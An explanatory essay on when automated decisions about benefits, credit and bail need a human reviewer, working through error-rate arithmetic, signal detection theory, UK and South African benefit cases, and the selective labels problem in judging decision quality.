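# When an automated decision should need a human reviewer, and what standard the reviewer should meet

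## What a human reviewer does in an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software reaches by applying rules or a statistical model to data about them. Public agencies use such software to award or refuse benefits, banks to grant credit, employers to screen applicants, hospitals to sort patients and online platforms to suspend accounts. The software need not use artificial intelligence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor, covers systems that follow fixed rules as well as systems that learn from data. Laws and company policies often require a person, called the human reviewer, to check the result. The reviewer can accept, change or reverse the software's decision about an individual case. If nobody takes part in a decision, or a person takes part too little to count legally, the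 decision is solely automated.

Those who require human review usually hope that a person will notice the machine's mistakes. Whether anyone does depends on ordinary details such as when a case reaches the reviewer and what the reviewer can see. Benefit claims are a good example because the path from claim to payment is short and the British and South African governments have had to describe parts of their processes in public.

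### From claim to payment

Suppose an agency pays a monthly grant to adults whose income falls below a fixed line. A claimant applies online. The software uses her application, the month's deposits into her bank account and her entries in the tax and unemployment databases to compute a score, which is the estimated probability that she is not entitled to the money. The agency chooses the threshold above which the software refuses a claim. If it chooses 0.7, the software pays a claim that scores 0.65 and refuses one that scores 0.75.

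People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for those of working age, can ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for an advance before their first payment. According to the DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official record from December 2025, the department runs a model that uses live claim data to calculate the probability that a request is fraudulent. Requests that score above a threshold then go to staff, according to *Good decision making*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*.

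South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month (about US$23) to adults with less than R624 a month. Its software compares bank deposits and government records with that limit, without calculating a probability. In *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (2025), a North Gauteng High Court challenge to the scheme, the applicants complained that the bank check shows how much money arrived but not why. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley gives two examples in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026): a deposit may be a temporary loan, or money the claimant is holding for someone else. The software would therefore refuse a woman with no income who borrowed R700 from a neighbour.

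Refusing her is a false positive, because the software flagged her as not entitled when she was. A false negative is the opposite mistake, paying somebody who is not entitled, such as a man who earns R3,000 a month in cash. The labels would swap if the software looked for people who qualify. Lawyers in the South African case call these exclusion errors and inclusion errors respectively, which are clearer terms for decisions about benefits.

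Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake, wrongful payments or wrongful refusals, but increases the other. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 claims come from people with no entitlement. At a threshold of 0.7, the software might refuse 80 of those 100 claims and 45 of the 900 good ones, which makes 65 wrong decisions and a machine error rate of 6.5%. At 0.5, it might refuse 90 of the bad claims and 110 of the good ones, which raises the error rate to 12%. An agency that counted only wrongful payments would consider the lower threshold an improvement, because those payments would fall from 20 to 10.

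The South African applicants cited research suggesting that the system falsely rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35%. Their counsel later put wrongful exclusions at up to 33% of applicants, as Roberts (2026) reported in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of the people who qualify and the second is a share of everyone who applies.

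### Where a person can enter

A reviewer can see the claim before the decision takes effect. The EDPS considers that oversight can matter most at this stage, because the reviewer can still stop a wrong decision before it affects anyone. The British advances model refers cases at this stage, and a member of staff looks at all the available information on a flagged request and approves or declines it. The Department for Work and Pensions does not show the reviewer the risk rating or reveal that the model sent the case. It also mixes in requests from a random control group, so that a reviewer cannot assume everything in the queue is suspect. Using the control group for comparison, the department found that in 2024–25 the model was around three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. The median delay for flagged requests that staff approve is one day longer than for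 requests "approved automatically".

That phrase is hard to reconcile with the department's statement that a person makes every payment decision. The department evidently approves some requests without anyone looking at them, and human review mainly comes before refusals. Reviewers can clear an honest claimant whom the model flagged, but they see a fraudulent request with a low score only if the random sample or some other control picks it up. Staff rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, according to a letter from the department's top official cited in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, while the department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. The department will not disclose how widely it uses the model, so outsiders cannot work out how often reviewers disagree with a flag.

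Review can also come after the decision, when the claimant asks for it. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Western, 2026), the British department tells people when it has automated a decision in their case and how to request a human review. An appeal has one advantage over any earlier check, because the claimant can supply information the machine never had. The woman with the R700 can explain that it was a loan and bring a letter from her neighbour.

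South Africa's rules took that advantage away. Claimants had to appeal online and could not submit new evidence, as the government conceded before the North Gauteng High Court. In the later hearing that Roberts covered, the government's counsel answered that refused claimants learn the reason and can correct the relevant database, after which the appeal tribunal checks the databases again. This would help somebody whose employment record is out of date, but not the woman with the loan, whose bank record is accurate. Counsel for the applicants told the same court that people lodge a million appeals a month and that 99% fail. That failure rate is weak evidence that the software is nearly always right, because the appeal repeats the check that produced the refusal. The High Court held in January 2025 that the design was unlawful. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the state's challenge on 25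 August 2026 and reserved judgment.

Even well-run appeals find only errors that hurt the claimant, since hardly anyone appeals against money they were not owed. Auditing decisions in bulk can find errors in either direction. A specialist team at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions checks a sample of benefit claims for accuracy. Using such checks, the department's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that it overpaid 3.2% of benefit spending because of fraud and error, and underpaid 0.4% because of its own mistakes. These are shares of spending, not of decisions, and they cover the whole benefit system, including both human and automated decisions.

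A sample measures errors but doesn't correct them for anyone outside it. To correct errors more widely, the department has Targeted Case Review, in which staff check existing Universal Credit claims and correct them. By March 2025 the programme had around 6,000 staff and had reviewed 1.15 million claims, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect. Those claims had already been in payment, some perhaps for a long time.

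### Layers and aims of oversight

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) fit these activities into a wider scheme that grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others. They define human oversight as deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, and they judge it by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe. Overseers monitor the system and intervene when they find a problem.

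The scheme has at least three layers. In the real-time layer, a person stops, changes or overrides individual outputs before they do harm, as the caseworker does with a flagged claim. In the systemic layer, people monitor aggregate results and change the system itself. For example, an analyst might notice that refusals have doubled in districts where families share bank accounts, and rewrite the deposit rule. In the compliance layer, officers enforce legal and contractual duties, for instance by ordering the agency to retrain its model after a run of complaints.

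One person may fill several of these roles. A caseworker who reverses a refusal and reports that ten more like it came in this week is working in the real-time layer and contributing to the systemic one. Appeals are harder to classify because they concern a single decision but come after the claimant has gone without the money. The division matters in practice because a caseworker can get the woman with the loan her money, but only someone with authority over the system can stop the software from counting everyone else's loans as income.

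Gaube and colleagues also set out three aims, in rising order of difficulty. The easiest is handover, where a person takes over when the machine fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. In an example from the EDPS, a benefits system passes on any claim in which the declared income conflicts with the income records. The EDPS also warns that systems are often poor at detecting their own limits. The borrowed R700 would not trigger a handover, because a deposit of that size looks ordinary.

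Detecting errors is more demanding for the reviewer, who must find mistakes among outputs that look normal and decide whether to override them. Success depends on whether the error is visible in the file, whether this particular reviewer can spot it, and whether the available remedy works. The hardest aim is synergy, in which person and machine together do better than either would separately. To achieve it, the reviewer must correct the wrong decisions and also leave the right ones alone.

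### Human alone, machine alone, both together

Finding out which of these an agency has achieved requires measuring, on comparable claims, how well people decide alone, how well the machine decides alone, and how well they decide together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a running synthesis of experiments on people working with AI, uses "augmentation" for a combination that beats the human alone and "synergy" for one that beats both the human alone and the machine alone.

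Suppose caseworkers alone get 12 claims in 100 wrong, the software alone gets 6 wrong, and caseworkers who review the software's decisions get 8 wrong. The agency could truthfully announce that the software had improved its caseworkers' decisions, but adding reviewers to the software raised the number of wrong decisions from 6 to 8. A rule that requires a reviewer should be judged by comparing the software alone with the two together. The pair can pass this test without showing synergy, which requires it to do better than either alone. If the software alone got 20 wrong and the pair got 14, adding reviewers would have reduced errors, but caseworkers alone would still have done better, with 12 wrong.

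One reason a competent caseworker may add so little is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes people who rely on the output instead of looking at the evidence themselves. It also describes the opposite failing, in which people who trust the machine too little, or themselves too much, overturn sound decisions. The EDPS concludes that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signed it.

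Reviewers can approve automated decisions without properly checking them even if they don't trust the system. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, many processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets prioritized volume over accuracy.

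### Two questions about the reviewer

Anyone who justifies requiring a human reviewer on grounds of accuracy must identify the machine's errors and the harm they do, then show that review removes more of that harm than it adds. Other justifications don't depend on accuracy. For example, a person may have a claim to a hearing even if the agency's software is rarely wrong.

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for a reviewer. The reviewer needs causal power, meaning their action can change the outcome, and epistemic access, meaning they know enough about the case and the system to see when to act. They also need self-control, which includes the ability to keep their attention on the work, and intentions that fit the role. South Africa's appeal process failed on epistemic access when it shut out new evidence. Robodebt's staff had the power to stop a notice, but management had given them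 a goal that didn't fit the role.

Whether to require a reviewer and how good the reviewer must be are connected questions. If the reason for requiring review is accuracy, the reviewer has to be able to catch errors. A legislature might require review because trained caseworkers caught half of all wrongful refusals in a trial. If the agency then gives the job to someone with ninety seconds per file and no access to the bank statements, it complies with the rule, but the trial is no longer a reason to expect the review to work. The researcher Ben Green criticizes oversight rules because there is a lack of evidence that people can do what the rules ask, and the legal phrase "meaningful human involvement" is meant to exclude reviewers in name only. How good a reviewer has to be also depends on the software. A caseworker who reduces errors when the software gets one claim in five wrong may add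 errors when it gets one in a hundred wrong.

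## When a reviewer removes more errors than they add

As software makes fewer errors, a reviewer has fewer to correct and more correct decisions that they might wrongly overturn. Whether review reduces errors overall therefore depends on the software's error rate as well as on the reviewer's skill.

### The arithmetic of review

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, sorts the results of review into four groups: errors the reviewer corrects, errors the reviewer accepts, correct outputs the reviewer needlessly changes, and ambiguous cases the reviewer escalates. Lonkar was writing about software that reads invoices and bank statements, but the groups fit a benefits office just as well. An escalated case can't be counted as right or wrong until someone decides it. In a system that works reasonably well, most cases fall outside all four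 groups because the software was right and the reviewer agreed.

Suppose an agency can only pay or refuse a claim, and someone can establish afterwards which was correct. Three rates then determine how review affects accuracy. The machine error rate, e, is the share of the software's decisions that are wrong before review. The catch rate, d, is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of the software's correct decisions that the reviewer changes.

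Wrong decisions now come from two sources. The reviewer misses some of the software's errors, which make up e(1 − d) of all decisions, and spoils some decisions that were right, which make up (1 − e)f. Adding them gives:

error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The error rate after review is lower than e only if e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f, meaning the reviewer corrects more decisions than they spoil. When there are only two possible answers, this is the same as requiring that override precision, the share of the reviewer's changes that turn a wrong decision into a right one, be above one half.

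Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 automated decisions, catching 40% of errors and wrongly changing 2% of correct decisions. If the software gets 5% wrong, the reviewer catches 200 of the 500 errors but spoils 190 of the 9,500 correct decisions. That leaves 490 wrong decisions (4.9%), ten fewer than without review. If a software update then cuts the machine error rate to 2%, the same reviewer catches 80 of the 200 errors but spoils 196 of the 9,800 correct decisions. That leaves 316 wrong decisions (3.16%), so the agency would now make fewer mistakes without the reviewer.

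The break-even point is e = f/(d + f), which is about 4.8% for this reviewer. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) calculates how good a reviewer must be at a given error rate for language models that revise existing answers, and the same calculation applies to people. To break even, the catch rate must be at least (1 − e)/e times the false override rate. That multiplier is 3 when the software gets 25% of cases wrong, 19 at 5%, and 49 at 2%. At a 2% error rate, a reviewer who wrongly changes 2% of correct decisions would therefore have to catch 98% of the errors. At 1%, the same reviewer would do net harm even if they caught every error.

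In one of Reitich's experiments, the model Llama 3.2 tried 500 arithmetic problems, then tried them again after seeing worked solutions from another model, Mistral. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers (40%) but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 wrong answers and changed 10 right answers to wrong ones.

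A reviewer can therefore be good at telling right from wrong outputs and still increase the total number of errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screened calls to a child-abuse hotline with the help of a risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the score when it was an incorrect estimate of risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This means d was higher than f, which is evidence of judgement. But the reviewer in the example above has a d twenty times as high as their f, and still adds more errors than they remove when the software gets 2% of cases wrong.

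The example also assumes that d and f stay constant as the software improves, but they may not. People find it harder to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones as AI systems advance, according to *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind. The mistakes a good system still makes may be the difficult ones. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three language models corrected 16.7% of its own errors, while the weaker two corrected 26.8% and 29.1%, though a model checking itself is only a loose analogy for a person checking a model. But a reviewer who learns that the software is reliable may also leave more of its correct decisions alone, which would lower f.

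Physicians in one recent experiment overturned too many of an AI's correct answers. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians, over a third of them final-year medical students, classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's recommendation. When the AI was right 90% of the time, the physicians' final answers were right 81% of the time. By the formula, they must have overturned at least 9.5% of the AI's correct answers (their false override rate) to end up at 81%, and more if they caught any of its errors.

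When a decision has more than two possible answers, a reviewer can notice a mistake and still fail to fix it. A caseworker may see that a monthly award is too low and replace it with another wrong amount. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), which uses the same formula for AI systems that correct scientific claims, therefore splits the catch rate into the share of errors detected and the share of those that are repaired. A reviewer who notices 80% of errors and repairs 80% of those has a catch rate of 64%.

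### When some mistakes cost more

So far a missed error and a needless override have counted the same, but often they shouldn't. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* gives the example of software that checks pills. A false alarm causes a minor disruption, while a missed error can lead to a patient getting the wrong drug. In a benefits agency that sends only refusals to its reviewers, a missed error leaves an eligible person without the grant, and a needless override pays somebody who doesn't qualify.

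Let M be the harm from a missed error, N the harm from a needless override and R the cost of reviewing one case. Review reduces expected harm if e × d × M is greater than (1 − e) × f × N + R.

Suppose the 10,000 decisions made by the software with a 2% error rate are all refusals, and a missed error does ten times as much harm as a needless override. Without review, the 200 errors do 2,000 units of harm, where one unit is the harm of a needless override. With review, the 120 remaining errors do 1,200 units and the 196 needless overrides add 196, for a total of 1,396. Review therefore cuts the harm by 30%, even though it raises the error rate by more than half. The override precision needed to break even is now only one in eleven, and the break-even error rate falls from 4.8% to 0.5%.

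| Machine error rate | Errors caught | Correct decisions spoiled | Error rate after review | Override precision | Harm avoided, in units, before the cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800 | 160 | 13.6% | 83% | 7,840 |
| 5% | 200 | 190 | 4.9% | 51% | 1,810 |
| 2% | 80 | 196 | 3.16% | 29% | 604 |
| 0.4% | 16 | 199 | 2.23% | 7% | −39 |

*The same reviewer (d = 40%, f = 2%) on 10,000 refusals, with a missed error costing ten units and a needless override one.*

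This result depends mostly on the ratio of ten, which can't be determined by measuring the software or the reviewer. An agency worried about fraud might choose two, and a charity that runs a food bank might choose fifty. The ratio also depends on which decisions the reviewer sees. If the agency also sends its awards for review, a reviewer who wrongly turns an award into a refusal does the same harm as software that wrongly refuses, so the reviewer's mistake must count as much as the software's, not one tenth as much.

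The last column can be compared with the cost of the review. If a needless override costs £50 and a missed error £500, review at a 2% error rate avoids about £3 of harm per case. A caseworker who costs the agency £30 an hour could spend six minutes on each file before the review cost more than it saved. At a 5% error rate, the limit is 18 minutes. But if every mistake cost £50, removing ten errors from 10,000 decisions would be worth only 5p a case, which is less than any human review would cost.

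Time also matters because reviewers who look longer find more errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the time needed to find an error varies randomly around an average. If the average is five minutes, a five-minute check finds 63% of errors and a ten-minute check finds 86%. Lijo then considers how long a sensible worker would look. If an error takes ten minutes to fix on the spot and 600 minutes to fix later, checking is worthwhile only when more than about 0.85% of outputs are wrong. Lijo assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct output, so the true threshold would be higher.

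By Lijo's formulas, a worker who makes the best use of their time would catch 83% of errors when 5% of outputs are wrong but only 58% when 2% are, because searching is less worthwhile as errors get rarer. A falling catch rate can therefore be rational, but it wastes time when the worker misjudges how accurate the machine is. With software that errs often, a worker who thinks it ten times more accurate than it is saves about 12 minutes of checking per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors surface, while one who thinks it ten times less accurate loses only seven minutes.

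### Four tests for requiring a reviewer

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) criticizes policies for rejecting rubber-stamping without providing any standard for what counts as meaningful oversight. A legislature could choose from at least four numerical standards for when to require a human reviewer.

It could set a ceiling, and require a reviewer wherever the machine error rate is above, say, 1%. This is the easiest test to administer because it measures only the software's error rate and not the reviewer's performance. Software with a 2% error rate would need a reviewer, and the reviewer in the table would raise that rate to 3.16%. A ceiling is a good way to find software that needs attention, but the remedy might be to repair or withdraw the software rather than add a reviewer.

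Whether a system meets a target error rate also depends on its reviewers. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system for the main US food benefit in which AI flags likely payment errors for people to correct, and cases without flags get ordinary review. If people corrected 60% of the real errors that the AI flagged, 24 jurisdictions would meet the target. If they corrected all of them, 27 would.

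A reviewer can improve software's decisions even if she would make more mistakes than the software when working alone. Requiring a person wherever people working alone make fewer mistakes than the machine is therefore a test of who should decide if only one of them can. Imagine a caseworker who gets 12% of claims wrong on her own, checking software that gets 5% wrong. If she replaced every decision with her own, the error rate would rise to 12%. Suppose instead that she intervenes only when the file contains strong evidence, such as a letter showing that a deposit was a loan, and so catches 40% of the software's errors and wrongly changes 1% of its correct decisions. Out of 10,000 decisions, she corrects 200 and wrongly changes 95, so the error rate falls from 5% to 3.95%. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion, and cites work in which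 people's adjustments help when they know something that the algorithm doesn't.

A reviewer who is more accurate than the software when working alone can also make its decisions worse. Suppose the software gets 5% of claims wrong, and a caseworker with a full hour per claim gets only 4% wrong. With ninety seconds to review each of the software's decisions, she might catch 10% of its errors and wrongly change 1% of its correct decisions, which would raise the error rate from 5% to 5.45%.

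A legislature could instead compare the person and machine together with the machine alone, which is the condition derived at the start. A pair can pass this test and still do worse than people alone. This happened in the heart-sound experiment when Schlicker and colleagues degraded the AI until it was right 60% and then 50% of the time. Physicians using the AI gave better answers than the AI did, but worse answers than physicians gave without help. The researchers therefore offer a second definition of success, that people with the AI should do no worse than people without it. If an agency's reviewers do better than the machine but worse than unaided people, the agency should stop using the machine.

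The remaining test is whether expected harm falls once the agency has weighted the different mistakes and added the cost of review. This is close to the EDPS's definition of effective oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Applying it can reverse the conclusion drawn from comparing error rates, in either direction. At a 2% error rate, review in the table increases the number of mistakes but reduces the harm. At 5%, if all mistakes are equally harmful, review reduces the number of mistakes too little to justify the caseworkers' wages.

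If accuracy is the reason for requiring a reviewer, the right test is whether review reduces expected harm, because people care about wrong decisions for the damage they do. But an agency can get the answer it wants by choosing how much weight to give each kind of error. Publishing the unweighted counts of errors removed and added alongside the result would help, because outsiders could then see whether the case for review depends on the weight given to wrongful refusals.

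### Why the override rate is not enough

Agencies often find it easier to count how many decisions their reviewers change than to find out whether the changes were right. Two offices could each review 10,000 decisions containing 500 errors and report the same override rate of 3%, or 300 changes. If 250 of the changes in one office are corrections and 50 are mistakes, the number of errors there falls to 300. If 50 of the changes in the other are corrections and 250 are mistakes, the number of errors there rises to 700.

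In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) express the change in accuracy as the override rate multiplied by the difference between the share of overrides that correct a wrong answer and the share that replace a right answer with a wrong one. The override rate alone shows how much influence the reviewer has, but not whether it helps or hurts accuracy. For example, *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes a study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Those judges could have improved on the tool's recommendations or made them worse. The same review cites work in which a subset of judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations, so a courthouse average may conceal both judges who do better than the tool and judges who do worse.

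A low override rate is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is reading the files. If the error rate is known from another source, the override rate limits how many errors reviewers could have caught. For example, if 5% of decisions are wrong and reviewers change 0.5% of decisions, they caught at most a tenth of the errors. If the override rate is zero, review changed no outcomes, but some may have needed changing.

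Error rates before and after review show whether the reviewer removed more errors than they added, but not how many of each. Reitich looks at a published test in which the language model GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 questions correctly and, after reviewing its own work, 183. The model might have reached that net loss of eight by correcting none of its nine errors and changing eight right answers to wrong ones, or by correcting all nine and changing seventeen. Those two cases would call for different remedies, and distinguishing them requires a record of each answer before and after review.

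### Ability and readiness to intervene

One reviewer may catch a larger share of errors than another because they are better at recognizing errors, or because they are more willing to intervene. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people decide when evidence is uncertain, separates these explanations.

A reviewer who opens a file forms an impression of how suspicious the decision looks. Wrong decisions look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. The mistaken refusal of the woman who borrowed R700 may look ordinary, while a correct refusal may look odd because the claimant has an unusual job. If the impressions left by right and wrong decisions each form a bell curve, the distance between the centres of the two curves is the reviewer's *sensitivity*, their ability to tell right decisions from wrong ones. The reviewer also needs a *criterion*,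 the level of suspicion above which they will override a decision. Lowering the criterion catches more errors but also overturns more correct decisions. To reduce one kind of mistake without increasing the other, the reviewer needs greater sensitivity.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the difference with a memory test. One person recognizes 84% of the faces they have seen before and wrongly claims to recognize 16% of new ones. Another recognizes 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognize half of the new ones. Both have a sensitivity of two standard deviations, which means they are equally good at telling old faces from new ones. The second person's average score is lower, at 74% compared with 84%, because they are readier to say yes.

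Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. The signal is an error, and they count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors. Someone must choose a standard of fairness before a report of unfairness can be classed as a hit or a false alarm. They argue that features of the task, the system and the person can affect both the person's sensitivity to errors and their tendency to report them.

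Sensitivity is z(d) − z(f), where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Psychologists write it d′, which is unrelated to the catch rate d. The criterion is −½[z(d) + z(f)], which is zero for someone with no leaning and positive for someone who wants strong evidence before intervening. The reviewer with a 40% catch rate and a 2% false override rate has a sensitivity of 1.8 and a criterion of 1.15, so they are already cautious. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, they would catch 82% of errors but wrongly override 18% of correct decisions, which would raise the error rate of software that starts at 5% to 18.4%.

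*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which designs tests for people who work with AI, gives the standard rule for how cautious a reviewer should be. If a missed error and a needless override are equally harmful, the reviewer should override only when the evidence is at least (1 − e)/e times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a right one, where e is the software's error rate. That ratio is 19 at a 5% error rate and 49 at 2%. With the 5% software, the best this reviewer can do is catch 23% of errors and spoil 0.6% of correct decisions, which lowers the error rate to 4.4%. With the 2% software, they should catch only 10% of errors and spoil about 0.1% of correct decisions, which lowers the error rate to 1.9%. If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a needless override, the required ratio at 2% drops from 49 to 4.9, and the reviewer should intervene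 far more often, catching about half the errors.

These figures qualify the earlier warning about better software. A reviewer who becomes more cautious about intervening as the machine improves need not do harm, but has very little to contribute. The harm comes from intervening too readily when the machine is seldom wrong. To avoid it, reviewers need to know roughly how often the machine errs, which they are poor at judging for themselves. In the heart-sound experiment, the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to zero, yet only one physician in eight later reported that it had become less reliable without being asked about changes in the system.

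The way software presents its output can also unintentionally shift a reviewer's criterion. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of words contained a given theme, some unaided and others with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation accepted a theme on weaker evidence than people without help. Those who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. Each person judged only 20 puzzles, and the criterion concerned accepting a theme, not overriding a machine, so the size of the shift may not carry over to case review. Monitoring accuracy alone, however, would not have revealed the shift. If reviewers start accepting refusals on weaker evidence and awarding fewer doubtful claims, the total number of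 errors may stay the same while more of them affect people who were entitled to the money.

An AI can help its reviewer by indicating which of its outputs are doubtful. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) models a person who follows the AI when its confidence is high enough and otherwise uses their own judgement. If the person is right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, but the AI's confidence barely distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, the paper's formula gives a joint accuracy of about 81%. With an AI that is right only 75% of the time but is usually much less confident when it is wrong, joint accuracy rises to 86%. The formula assumes that the person knows how reliable both parties are, which real reviewers seldom do. In an experiment with 110 people who judged which colour of moving dot was most common, more informative confidence scores did improve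 their decisions. An agency that buys the software with the lowest error rate may therefore not get the lowest error rate once a person reviews the software's decisions.

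## Measuring decision quality when the right answer is uncertain

The arithmetic so far assumes that someone can later establish whether a decision was right. Whatever they treat as the correct answer is the *reference standard*. For software that checks pills, the standard is easy to set because a pill either matches the prescription or it doesn't. With grants, loans and bail, people may disagree about the correct answer or never learn it. Two honest auditors can then report different error rates for the same software because they chose different standards.

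### What to count as correct

The most concrete standard is what happens after the decision, such as whether a borrower repays or a defendant comes to court. But a good outcome is not the same as a good decision, as *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out, because the outcome also depends on luck. A judge who releases somebody with a one-in-fifty chance of missing court has probably decided well even if that person fails to appear. Luck mostly averages out over thousands of cases. It is harder to correct for decisions that prevent the outcome from happening. For example, a bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

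When events don't reveal the right answer, experts can supply one. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) concerns predictions of neurological recovery, where the choice of treatment determines whether anyone observes the outcome. It scores predictions against the real outcome where that is certain, and elsewhere against experts' guesses about what would have happened. Errors in those guesses matter more as software improves. If a panel gets 3% of its answers wrong, independently of the software, then software with a true error rate of 2% would appear to be wrong about 4.9% of the time, mostly because of the panel's mistakes.

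A cheaper option is to have another caseworker decide the claim without seeing the software's answer. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, recommends blind comparisons like this because they guard against automation bias. When the two answers differ, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If two caseworkers disagree about 10% of yes-or-no claims, their error rates must average at least 5%. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both people read the same file. If the file shows a R700 deposit but not that the woman borrowed the money, both caseworkers will probably refuse her claim.

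Agencies can easily count reversals on appeal, but the count is a poor guide to the error rate. Suppose software refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. A hundred of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, along with 50 whom the software refused correctly, and the tribunal reverses 60 decisions, all of them wrong. The agency could report that appeals overturned 0.6% of refusals, and its critics that 40% of appeals succeeded, but the true error rate is 10%. Neither figure counts the errors against the 900 wrongly refused claimants who didn't appeal, perhaps because they didn't understand the letter or had nobody to help them. An agency could even reduce reversals by making it harder to appeal. A tribunal may also reverse a decision because of a document the claimant produced later, even though the software decided correctly on the evidence it had. Reversals are more useful for finding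 out what kinds of mistakes the software makes than for estimating how many it makes.

A lawyer would ask whether the agency applied the right rule to properly gathered evidence. This test can expose faults that the other standards miss. South Africa's grant software may have counted deposits as its designers intended, but the High Court still held the scheme's design unlawful. But a lawful decision can be factually wrong, for example if an employer filed a false tax return. Where the law gives officials discretion, two opposite decisions may both be lawful. Court rulings are also too rare to yield an error rate.

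For benefits, the best standard is probably to investigate a random sample of all decisions, including awards. The auditors should reach their own answer before they see the software's, and be able to phone the claimant and ask for documents. This costs far more than counting appeals, but it covers people who never appealed and facts missing from the file.

### The selective labels problem

Sometimes no investigation can establish the right answer. Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants, releases 800 and detains 200. Of the 800, 120 miss their court date, and the court can count those releases as mistakes. The judge may also have detained people who would have appeared, but the records don't show these mistakes. The judge's error rate could therefore be anywhere from 12%, if every detention was necessary, to 32%, if none was.

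Now suppose an algorithm would also detain 200 of the same 1,000 people, but the judge detained only 120 of those 200. The judge released the other 80, so the records show whether they came to court. The judge also detained 80 people whom the algorithm would release, and nobody can know whether they would have come to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because earlier decisions determine which people have outcomes, or "labels", that can be used for scoring.

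Dropping the detained people and scoring both the judge and the algorithm on the 800 who were released can bias the comparison, because the judge didn't choose those 800 at random. A defendant whose sister came to the hearing and promised to drive him to court may be safer to release than another man with an identical record, but the algorithm has only the record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that when the judge has information missing from the data, researchers can often establish only a range for the algorithm's performance.

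Retraining an algorithm on the results of its own decisions can make it worse. In a toy example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only one type of applicant, and every applicant it accepts succeeds. Retraining on these results makes the model ever more confident, but the results can't show whether it was wrong to reject anyone. This problem affects many decisions that screen people in or out, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

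Benefits agencies are better placed than courts to check whether their decisions were right. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes answers that exist but stay hidden from answers that come into existence only if the system accepts the person. An auditor can usually find out whether a refused claimant was entitled to the money, which is an answer of the first kind. Whether a detained defendant would have returned to court is of the second kind, because the defendant was never released.

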